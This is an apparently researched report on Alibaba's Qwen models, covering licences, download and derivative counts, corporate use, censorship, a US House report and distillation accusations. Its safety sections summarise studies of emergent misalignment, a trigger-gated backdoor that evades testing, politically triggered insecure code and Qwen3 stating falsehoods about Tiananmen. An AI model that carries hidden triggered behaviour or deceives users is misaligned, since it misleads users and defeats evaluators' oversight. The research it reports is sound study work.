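Alibaba's own licences resemble Meta's. Meta released Llama 2 about two weeks before the first Qwen weights came out, under a licence with a user threshold and a ban, almost identical to Alibaba's, on using the model to improve other language models. Meta replaced the ban with a naming rule with Llama 3.1, in July 2024, and Alibaba made a similar change two months later.

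| Clause | Llama 3.1 licence | Qwen licence (2024) | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User threshold | 700 million a month | 100 million a month | None |
| Naming | "Built with Llama" on products, and "Llama" at the start of a new model's name | "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" in a new model's documentation | None |
| Acceptable use | A binding policy with a list of banned uses | Export controls and other laws | None |

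Forkast's *Alibaba pioneers revenue share on open weight models* notes that Meta allows free commercial use below its user threshold, and Alibaba does the same. The practical gap between the two thresholds is even wider than the numerical one, because Meta counts a company's users only once, in the month before the model's release. Its rule therefore affects only companies that were already enormous. Alibaba's licence has no such date, so a product that later grows past 100 million users needs permission at that point.

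Meta requires any company that releases a model trained on Llama's output to begin the model's name with "Llama", while for Qwen a line in the documentation is enough.

Meta's acceptable-use policy is part of its licence and bans, among other things, military applications, weapons development and disinformation. Alibaba also lists prohibited uses in its *Model Governance*, which describes Qwen as "intended for lawful, constructive purposes" and forbids using it to cause harm. But neither the Qwen licence nor Apache 2.0 refers to this list, so it isn't a licence condition for someone who runs a downloaded copy.

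In late 2024, the 72B Qwen model's licence was stricter than Llama's about large companies but less strict about names and uses. From April 2025, Qwen3's licence was more permissive than Llama's on all three.

### What Apache 2.0 doesn't provide

A licence covers only what the developer publishes. For Qwen3, Alibaba published the weights, the code needed to run them and a technical report, but not the training data or the full training code. Users can fine-tune the model, but they can't rebuild it, remove a document from its training data or check directly whether it was trained on a benchmark. That is why Wu and colleagues had to test whether the models had memorised MATH-500 questions by asking them to complete partial ones.

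Apache 2.0 was written for software, which programmers change by editing the source code. It defines "source" as "the preferred form for making modifications". A model's weights arguably fit that definition for someone who wants to fine-tune the model, but they don't fit it for someone who wants to know why the model gives a certain answer or to retrain it without copyrighted books.

Open-source AI requires more than open weights. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a separate definition for AI in 2024. It requires the weights, the code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent one. The developer doesn't have to release every training document, but does have to explain where the data came from and how it was selected.

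Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the OSI's definition in August 2026 and found that none came with the required data recipe. That requirement comes from the OSI's newer definition for AI, but the ten points Mozilla prints are from the older software definition, which covers matters such as free redistribution and doesn't mention training data.

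Qwen3 would fail the same requirement. Its technical report gives the number of tokens and describes how the team filtered and generated text, but doesn't list the sources or their proportions. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* gives Alibaba no points for disclosing which of its products supply user data for training. The privacy policy of Qwen Chat, Alibaba's chatbot, allows the use of "de-identified user content" to improve its models, but Alibaba hasn't said which other products contribute.

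Some developers release everything, including the Allen Institute, which publishes the data and training code for its OLMo models. Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium that did the same. But full openness hasn't brought many downloads. Lambert and Brand count 14.8 million for the Allen Institute between August 2025 and late March 2026, while Qwen had more than ten times as many in February alone. Most people who download models evidently don't insist on open data, though the gap doesn't mean that they avoid it, since the OLMo family is much smaller.

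Neither licence obliges Alibaba to release future models. The Qwen licence explicitly excludes any obligation to support its models or develop further versions, and Apache 2.0 offers the model "as is" with no promise of updates. Alibaba was therefore free to release Qwen3 under Apache 2.0 and keep later flagships closed.

### Did restricted licences reduce downloads?

If Apache 2.0 were a major reason for Qwen's popularity, the models without it should have far fewer downloads. Four of the 27 Qwen models in Lambert and Brand's May 2026 lists have restricted licences:

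| Model | Licence | Downloads (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen Research | 89.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct | Qwen Research | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Qwen | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct | Qwen | 6.1 |

Together they had 182.2 million downloads, 14% of the total for the listed Qwen models. They averaged 46 million each, while the other 23 averaged 49 million. Within the Qwen2.5 generation, where users could choose between licences, the restricted models had 26% of the downloads. A model can reach tens of millions of downloads without Apache 2.0, even under a licence that forbids commercial use.

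Comparisons of individual models give mixed evidence on whether the non-commercial licence deterred downloads. Among the vision models, the non-commercial 3B had 80.0 million downloads and the Apache-licensed 7B, released at the same time, had 64.6 million. Among the text models, the 3B had fewer downloads than the 1.5B and the 7B, which is consistent with a deterrent effect. But the 1.5B received a burst of probably automated requests soon after its release, and popular example code used the 1.5B and the 7B.

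The move to Apache 2.0 didn't produce an obvious jump in downloads either. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct averaged about 4.4 million downloads a month. The original Qwen3-4B averaged 3.6 million and its instruct-only update 4.6 million, although Qwen's total traffic was much higher by then. Together, the two 4B versions were downloaded more than the 3B, but they also offered users a choice between two kinds of model.

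Download counts for other developers' models don't show a clear advantage for Apache 2.0. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose licence carries Meta's restrictions, had 152.4 million downloads. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an older model of similar size under Apache 2.0, had 58.7 million. Lambert and Brand attribute Llama 3's popularity partly to its "permissive license", though that licence is less permissive than Apache 2.0. A threshold of 700 million or 100 million users makes no practical difference to a developer with a few thousand.

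All this is weak evidence about the licence's effect, mainly because Hugging Face doesn't record why someone downloads a model. The Qwen Research licence allows research and evaluation, so many downloads of the 3B models may have complied with it. Someone running an automated test that loads a model ten times a day has no reason to switch models because of a ban on commercial use.

Licence terms should most affect companies that put a model into a product. Download counts measure these companies' use least accurately, because one download can supply any number of servers. If the research licence had driven away every company that wanted to build a product on Qwen2.5-3B, the download count might have barely changed.

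Some users may not know the terms. Ollama, a program that runs models on personal computers, includes the text of the research licence on its page *qwen2.5:3b*. But Voxel51's software catalogue lists the vision model as Apache 2.0 on its page *Qwen/Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct*, while Hugging Face lists it under the research licence. A company that relied on the catalogue could break the licence without realising it.

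There is also no way to observe how the same model would have done under another licence. Qwen2.5-3B might have had 150 million downloads with Apache 2.0. The permissive licence on most models may have helped the restricted ones, if developers adopted Qwen's tools and tutorials for the 7B model and then tried other sizes.

Mozilla and the research firm SlashData asked about 1,400 developers what made open models difficult to use. The most common answers were the cost of hardware (27%) and concerns about security, privacy or compliance (26%). Licence terms weren't among the ten difficulties listed, though some people may have counted them under compliance. Developers who had given up on open models mentioned compliance about as often as those who still used them. This suggests licensing isn't a common reason for giving up on open models, but the survey covered such models in general, and most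 of them have fairly generous terms.

### New conditions for Qwen3.8-Max

In 2026 Alibaba returned to a restrictive licence for its largest open model. The Next Web's *Alibaba wants to charge the biggest users of its ‘open’ AI model* reported the plan before the release, citing people familiar with it. Forkast grouped Alibaba with Moonshot as companies that wanted a share of their users' revenue, and contrasted them with DeepSeek, which charges nothing.

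The GitHub page for the new series has no general promise like the one for Qwen3. Instead, Qwen directs users to the licence file that comes with each model. For Qwen3.8-Max, this is a custom licence with two main conditions:

- A company whose product has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must credit the model, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.
- A business that offers the model as a service, or sells an AI work assistant built on it, needs a separate licence if its total revenue exceeds $50 million in any 12 consecutive months. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026) adds that internal use is exempt, as are certain single-purpose tools.

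A bank with billions in revenue can therefore run Qwen3.8-Max for its own staff without paying Alibaba, while a medium-sized cloud company that rents the model out has to negotiate. The revenue threshold for giving credit works out at $240 million a year, nearly five times the threshold for needing a separate licence. The credit rule matters mainly for large products that don't need a separate licence, such as a popular game with talking characters.

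The limit in the earlier Qwen licences was based on the number of users, so it could affect a huge free app and miss a profitable business with few customers. The new limit targets companies that compete with Alibaba's own cloud and office products. It conflicts with the OSI's Open Source Definition, which doesn't allow a licence to discriminate against fields of activity. The research licence conflicted with the same rule.

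The smaller Qwen3.8-27B has an ordinary Apache 2.0 licence, so a company can use and fine-tune it at any level of revenue. eWeek describes the licence as a way to attract developers who will have to pay once they succeed and need the larger model. That overstates the pressure on them, because they can stay with the 27B or switch to another developer's large model. Alibaba has continued this split with Qwen4, keeping the flagship's weights closed and releasing Qwen4-35B-A3B under Apache 2.0.

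### Possible Chinese curbs and the copies already released

Apache 2.0 can't protect future releases from government policy. Beijing has been considering limits on foreign access, which TNW called a bigger threat to Qwen than its American competitors. TNW gave no details of which models the limits might cover or when they might take effect. Limits on only the best models might have little effect on Qwen's downloads, because most of those are of small models.

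New rules would have much less effect on models that are already out. Apache 2.0 grants a copyright licence that is "perpetual" and "irrevocable", so Alibaba can't withdraw it even if its strategy changes or a government asks it to. If Alibaba releases a later version under stricter terms, the earlier version keeps its original ones. Alibaba did replace one model's Apache 2.0 text with the Qwen licence, but anyone who had already downloaded that model under Apache 2.0 could keep using their copy on those terms.

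The licence also allows anyone to redistribute the files. If Alibaba deleted Qwen3-8B from Hugging Face, a user with a copy could upload it again, and the model would run as before because it doesn't need to contact Alibaba's servers. Governments could still restrict its use by law.

Users' rights are less secure under Alibaba's own licences. These licences don't include the words "perpetual" or "irrevocable", and Alibaba can end the licence of anyone who breaks the terms, who must then delete the model. Unlike Apache 2.0, they also require users to comply with export controls, including China's. If China restricted the foreign use of models already released, someone abroad who kept running Qwen2.5-72B could be in breach of the licence as well as Chinese law.

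Deleting the official copies would still disrupt software that fetches Qwen models automatically from Alibaba's account. Developers would have to point it to a copy elsewhere, and Hugging Face would count those downloads under the new host's name. Qwen's official download total could then stop growing even if people used the models as much as before.

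## What others built on Qwen, and the objections

A second way to measure Qwen's adoption is to count derivatives, the models that people make from Qwen models and publish. An automated test that loads Qwen3-0.6B a thousand times can add a thousand downloads but no derivatives, because a derivative requires someone to train, merge or convert a model and upload it under a new name.

### Qwen's share of new derivatives

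People who upload a model to Hugging Face can tag it with the model it is based on, such as base_model:Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The count of derivatives leaves out models uploaded without this tag and models that companies fine-tune and keep on their own servers.

Lambert and Brand count a derivative only if it has had more than five downloads and its parent is on their list of tracked models. They leave out GGUF and MLX conversions, which add no training. By this measure, Qwen's share of each month's new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11%.

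The 69% figure covers only the month in which Qwen3.5 came out. Lambert and Brand give Qwen a slowly growing base of 40% or more since May 2025. They write that Qwen became the leading choice as early as June 2024, but they attribute that month's peak mostly to spam, and Meta led in the second half of the year. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* puts Qwen in first place by mid-2025, which is a safer date.

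Chinese models were the basis for 70% of new derivatives in February 2026, and Qwen accounted for nearly all of that share. DeepSeek is far more popular among the largest models, but few people can afford to fine-tune a model with 671 billion parameters.

Software can also create derivatives. According to ifeng's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), an account of Hugging Face's autumn report, programs that identified themselves as AI agents created about one in seven new repositories in September 2026. Counting only repositories with at least five downloads would exclude few of these.

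### Why the totals range from 113,000 to 300,000

Published totals for Qwen derivatives differ widely, even within the same month. The August figure from Hugging Face comes from a passage that Constellation Research quotes.

| Published | Derivatives | Reported by | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Over 113,000 | Hugging Face | The Qwen family |
| March 2026 | Over 200,000 | Hugging Face | All models that tag Qwen |
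| August 2026 | 151,448 | Constellation Research | Qwen-based models on Hugging Face |
| August 2026 | Over 300,000 | Rai | Alibaba's own count, undefined |
| December 2026 | Over 170,000 | ifeng | Models built on Qwen |

The figures of 113,000, 151,448 and 170,000 are consistent with a single growing count. Hugging Face reported 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026. At that rate, the count would take about six to seven months to grow from 113,000 to 151,448, so the 113,000 published in March probably dates from around January. The same rate from the end of July would bring the count to between 172,000 and 175,000 by 20 November, close to the latest figure of 170,000.

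The 200,000 figure is a looser count of models on the same site, and Alibaba's 300,000 is probably looser still. If the 200,000 count grew in proportion to the stricter one, it would have reached about 268,000 by August. Models on ModelScope could account for the rest of Alibaba's 300,000. Alibaba hasn't explained its number, so it shouldn't be compared with Hugging Face's figures for other developers.

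By Hugging Face's stricter count in August, Google had 82,506 derivatives and Meta had about 58,000. The third-largest source was Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed copies of models and copies prepared for fine-tuning, many of them Qwen models. Someone who fine-tunes one of these Qwen copies may name Unsloth as the parent, so Qwen's total may miss some of its descendants.

Few of the 170,000 Qwen derivatives are likely to have many users. About half of all models on Hugging Face have had fewer than 200 downloads, and the derivatives must include many student exercises and abandoned experiments.

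### DeepSeek's reasoning in Qwen models

The best-known Qwen derivatives come from a competitor, DeepSeek. When it released R1 in January 2025, it also released six smaller models trained on R1's written reasoning. Four were built on Qwen2.5 models and two on Llama.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo et al., 2025) describes the method. DeepSeek assembled about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 with reasoning and the rest covering tasks such as writing and factual questions. It then fine-tuned each small model on them, without adding reinforcement learning. The Qwen team later used the same kind of training in the off-policy phase for Qwen3.

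| Distilled model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 |
| 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 49.0 |
| 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 59.1 |
| 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 65.2 |

The 32B Qwen model beat the 70B Llama model in competition mathematics and came within about three points of it in science. DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on Qwen2.5-32B, without R1's examples, and reached only 47.0 on AIME 2024. The Qwen team also found that distillation worked better than reinforcement learning for its 8B model.

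By 23 May 2026, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had 24.7 million downloads, and R1 itself had 24.8 million. The distilled model's downloads count for DeepSeek because DeepSeek's account hosts the files, although Alibaba did the pretraining. If someone fine-tunes the distilled model and names it as the parent, the derivative also counts for DeepSeek.

### Airbnb's customer service

Companies seldom disclose which open models they use, but Airbnb has done so twice. In October 2025 its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company relied heavily on Qwen, which he called "very good" and "fast and cheap". MENA Startup Digest's *Airbnb Selects Alibaba’s Qwen AI Over ChatGPT For Customer Service Needs*, citing Bloomberg, adds that Chesky didn't consider ChatGPT's integration features quite ready for Airbnb's needs.

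Airbnb told a congressional investigation in 2026 that it runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another, which Airbnb fine-tuned, summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

Together these systems handle about 120 million items a year. Airbnb could run them all from a single download of each model, and its private fine-tuned versions wouldn't appear among the derivatives on Hugging Face. Airbnb told the investigators that it had paid no Chinese model developer, so this use doesn't show up in Alibaba's revenue either.

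Public institutions have also built on Qwen, as AI Singapore did with Sea-Lion. But a national programme and a company with its own engineers are unusual users, so we can't infer from them how many ordinary businesses run Qwen.

### Qwen in safety research

Researchers use Qwen because they can retrain it, examine its internal workings, and choose from many sizes with the same design. The studies of random rewards on Qwen2.5-Math depended on these features, as has much research on how fine-tuning can make a model unsafe.

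In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and several open models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that had undisclosed security flaws. They then asked the models questions unrelated to code, such as what a model would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original gave none.

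In another version of the training data, the user asked for insecure code for a computer-security class. The code was the same, but GPT-4o trained on this data didn't develop the hostile behaviour. The behaviour therefore depended on the code's apparent purpose as well as its flaws.

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct behaved most like GPT-4o among the open models, though the effect was weaker. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) found in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that about 6% of its answers were misaligned and only 67% were coherent. They got a much clearer effect by training Qwen2.5 models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, with up to 40% of answers misaligned and 99% coherent. The effect appeared even in the 0.5B model, which a student can retrain on one graphics card.

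When so much research uses one model family, a finding may apply only to that family. Random rewards raised Qwen's mathematics scores but mostly failed to raise those of Llama and OLMo. Emergent misalignment, however, also appears in other families. Betley and colleagues found it in GPT-4o, and Turner and colleagues reproduced it in Llama and Gemma.

Open models in general are now standard in AI research. According to ifeng, papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered those that used only closed ones by three to one at the latest NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, three leading conferences.

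### Answers about Chinese politics

Many people object to Qwen because Chinese law influences what it will say. US lawmakers investigating Airbnb complained that Chinese models "manipulate what they say and suppress what they do not", according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models*.

China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that undermines state power or national unity. A technical standard from February 2024 sets out how providers should test for this. They need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it has to refuse at least 95% of them. They also need at least 500 questions that it should answer, including some about China's political system. It may refuse no more than 5% of these, so a model that refuses everything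 about China would fail.

The rules apply to services for the public in China, so someone who runs Qwen in Berlin doesn't have to follow them. Running a model locally also avoids any filter on Alibaba's servers. But Alibaba trains its models with the Chinese market in mind, and the effects of that training remain in the weights.

*AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds* (Wiggers, 2025) describes a developer's test with 50 requests for text critical of governments, such as an essay on Chinese internet censorship. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct complied with most of the requests in English but with only about half of the politically sensitive ones in Chinese.

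Leonard Lin, a developer unrelated to Qwen's former lead, found the reverse in *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct* (2024). Qwen2-7B-Instruct refused far less often in Chinese than in English, though its Chinese answers tended to follow the government's position. The test used questions the model was known to refuse in English, which inflates the English refusal rate. Refusal rates alone also aren't enough to measure bias, since an answer that repeats the official line counts as compliance.

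*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) reports that Qwen3 models often made false statements about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. The same models occasionally answered correctly, so they had learned the facts in pretraining and were later trained not to state them.

If the knowledge is still there, users can recover some of it. Casademunt and colleagues got more truthful answers by leaving out the chat template, by putting a few examples in the prompt, and by fine-tuning the model on examples of honesty unrelated to China. No method removed all the false answers. Lin found that Dolphin, a version of Qwen2 that outside developers fine-tuned on their own data, largely lacked the problem.

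Fine-tuning that works in one language may fail in another. The US search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions that the original avoided, but in the test Wiggers describes, Perplexity's version still refused many requests in Chinese. Fine-tuning a model on an unrelated task, such as hotel bookings, can't be expected to correct its account of 1989. These limits hardly matter for Airbnb's support summaries, but a publisher that uses Qwen for history lessons should check the answers in every language it offers.

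### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. In the foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), they compare these models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American phone companies bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment.

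The chairmen's evidence of dependence comes from three companies: Airbnb, Anysphere and the delivery company DoorDash. Anysphere built the Composer 2 model in its Cursor coding tool on a model from Moonshot. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. It estimated that replacing one that was embedded in a larger system could take up to six months.

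DoorDash also told the committees that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately, IANS reports. That would be faster than replacing radio equipment on thousands of towers. Companies that run Qwen3 have a perpetual Apache 2.0 licence, so Alibaba can't cut off the copies they already have. They could still become dependent on future versions, particularly if Alibaba keeps more of its best models closed.

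Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the committees cite China's 41% share of downloads over the previous year to show the scale of adoption. Hugging Face had published the same percentage in March. The figure is a weak measure of use by American companies because it covers downloads worldwide and includes automated requests. When Longpre and colleagues removed repeat downloads from their data on newer models, China's share was 17.1%.

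Data theft is the easiest security concern to answer. When a company runs a model on its own servers, its customers' messages don't have to pass through China, and the committees accept that hosting in the United States substantially reduces this risk. They are more worried about what may be hidden in the model, which local hosting doesn't address. An agent with access to a company's files and the internet could do harm even from an American server.

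One of their examples is research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned a politically sensitive subject. The security company CrowdStrike (2025) reported this effect for DeepSeek-R1 in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*. The model wrote seriously flawed code 19% of the time when the prompt mentioned no such subject, but 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike didn't conclude that anyone had intended this, and suggested it could be a side effect of political training. The DeepSeek figures may not apply to Qwen.

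Work by Betley and colleagues gives some support to the worry about hidden behaviour. They trained a version of GPT-4o that gave hostile answers only when a prompt contained a certain trigger, so a test without the trigger would have missed the problem. But GPT-4o is an American model, and the experiment shows that fine-tuned models from any country need testing.

Much of the other evidence concerns other developers. The committees cite a Chinese military tender that required DeepSeek, and an assessment that Zhipu's newest model can build complete cyberattacks. According to Bot Mutiny, someone could reduce that model's refusals from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. This is a serious argument against releasing the weights of very capable models, but it applies to American open models too and has little bearing on the risk of using a small Qwen model to summarise phone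 calls.

The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from high-risk uses in critical infrastructure. They also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Anysphere's case supports that proposal, because the public learned about the Moonshot model only after an independent developer identified it. The Trump administration has considered a milder rule that would require companies such as Airbnb to disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites, according to the Reuters story *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

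Restrictions would also cost money. Chinese industry experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) called the investigation politically driven and warned of higher costs for American companies and consumers. The newspaper belongs to China's ruling party, but the committees partly agree about costs. Their chairmen acknowledge in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026) that companies may choose these models for competitive performance, lower costs and greater customization. The chairmen want the United States to develop open models to replace the Chinese ones.

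Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, supports the report. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes his prediction that companies will ignore security to save money up front. Western alternatives improved in the autumn of 2026, when Meta, Nvidia and others released new open models. By the end of November, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had 2.44 million downloads and Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B had 1.25 million.

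### The distillation accusation

American officials also accuse Alibaba of improving Qwen with answers taken from American models. Training one model on another's output, called distillation, is a standard method, and Alibaba used it to train the small Qwen3 models from larger Qwen models. The dispute is about training on the output of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, because both companies' terms forbid using it to build competing models.

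In June 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation attack it had detected. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) cites a letter seen by Reuters, in which Anthropic attributed the campaign to operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab. Alibaba didn't respond to the Global Times, which published the article.

In September three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made a broader accusation in a joint advisory on distillation. They wrote that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from American models over millions of requests. The agencies alleged that the companies hid their identity by sending requests through other firms' services and through a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations", and that they used prompts designed to extract a model's hidden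 reasoning.

The agencies write that Alibaba distilled Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve skills including software engineering, customer-service dialogue and the creation of images and characters.

Qwen2.5 and the Qwen3 text models came out before late 2025, so this campaign can't explain their quality. Those two generations, together with the vision and coding models built on them, account for about 97% of the Qwen downloads in Lambert and Brand's May 2026 lists. Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, is the first general-purpose generation that could have benefited fully from it.

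The agencies aren't consistent about dates, however. They say in their summary that the six companies had been extracting data since at least late 2024, which would include the period when Alibaba was developing Qwen3. They also say DeepSeek distilled models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But both American models came out after mid-2025, and the original R1 had been available since January 2025.

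The Chinese government rejected the accusation. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson called it groundless and without legal basis, and described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use. The ministry accused the United States of double standards, offered to discuss AI on equal terms and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The foreign ministry called the claims unfounded accusations and smears, according to *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026).

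These replies defend distillation in general, which the American agencies also call legitimate and useful, but they don't address the specific claims about proxies and disguised requests. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not say that Beijing directed them.

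The charge of double standards has some basis, since the ministry says American companies have disclosed distilling many Chinese models. But Qwen3's Apache 2.0 licence doesn't stop anyone from training another model on its answers, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid comparable uses of their models. Alibaba's own main licence had a similar ban until September 2024.

Outsiders can't determine how much Qwen owes to American models. The Qwen team writes in its papers that its own models generated much of the synthetic data, but nobody outside Alibaba can check this without the training data.
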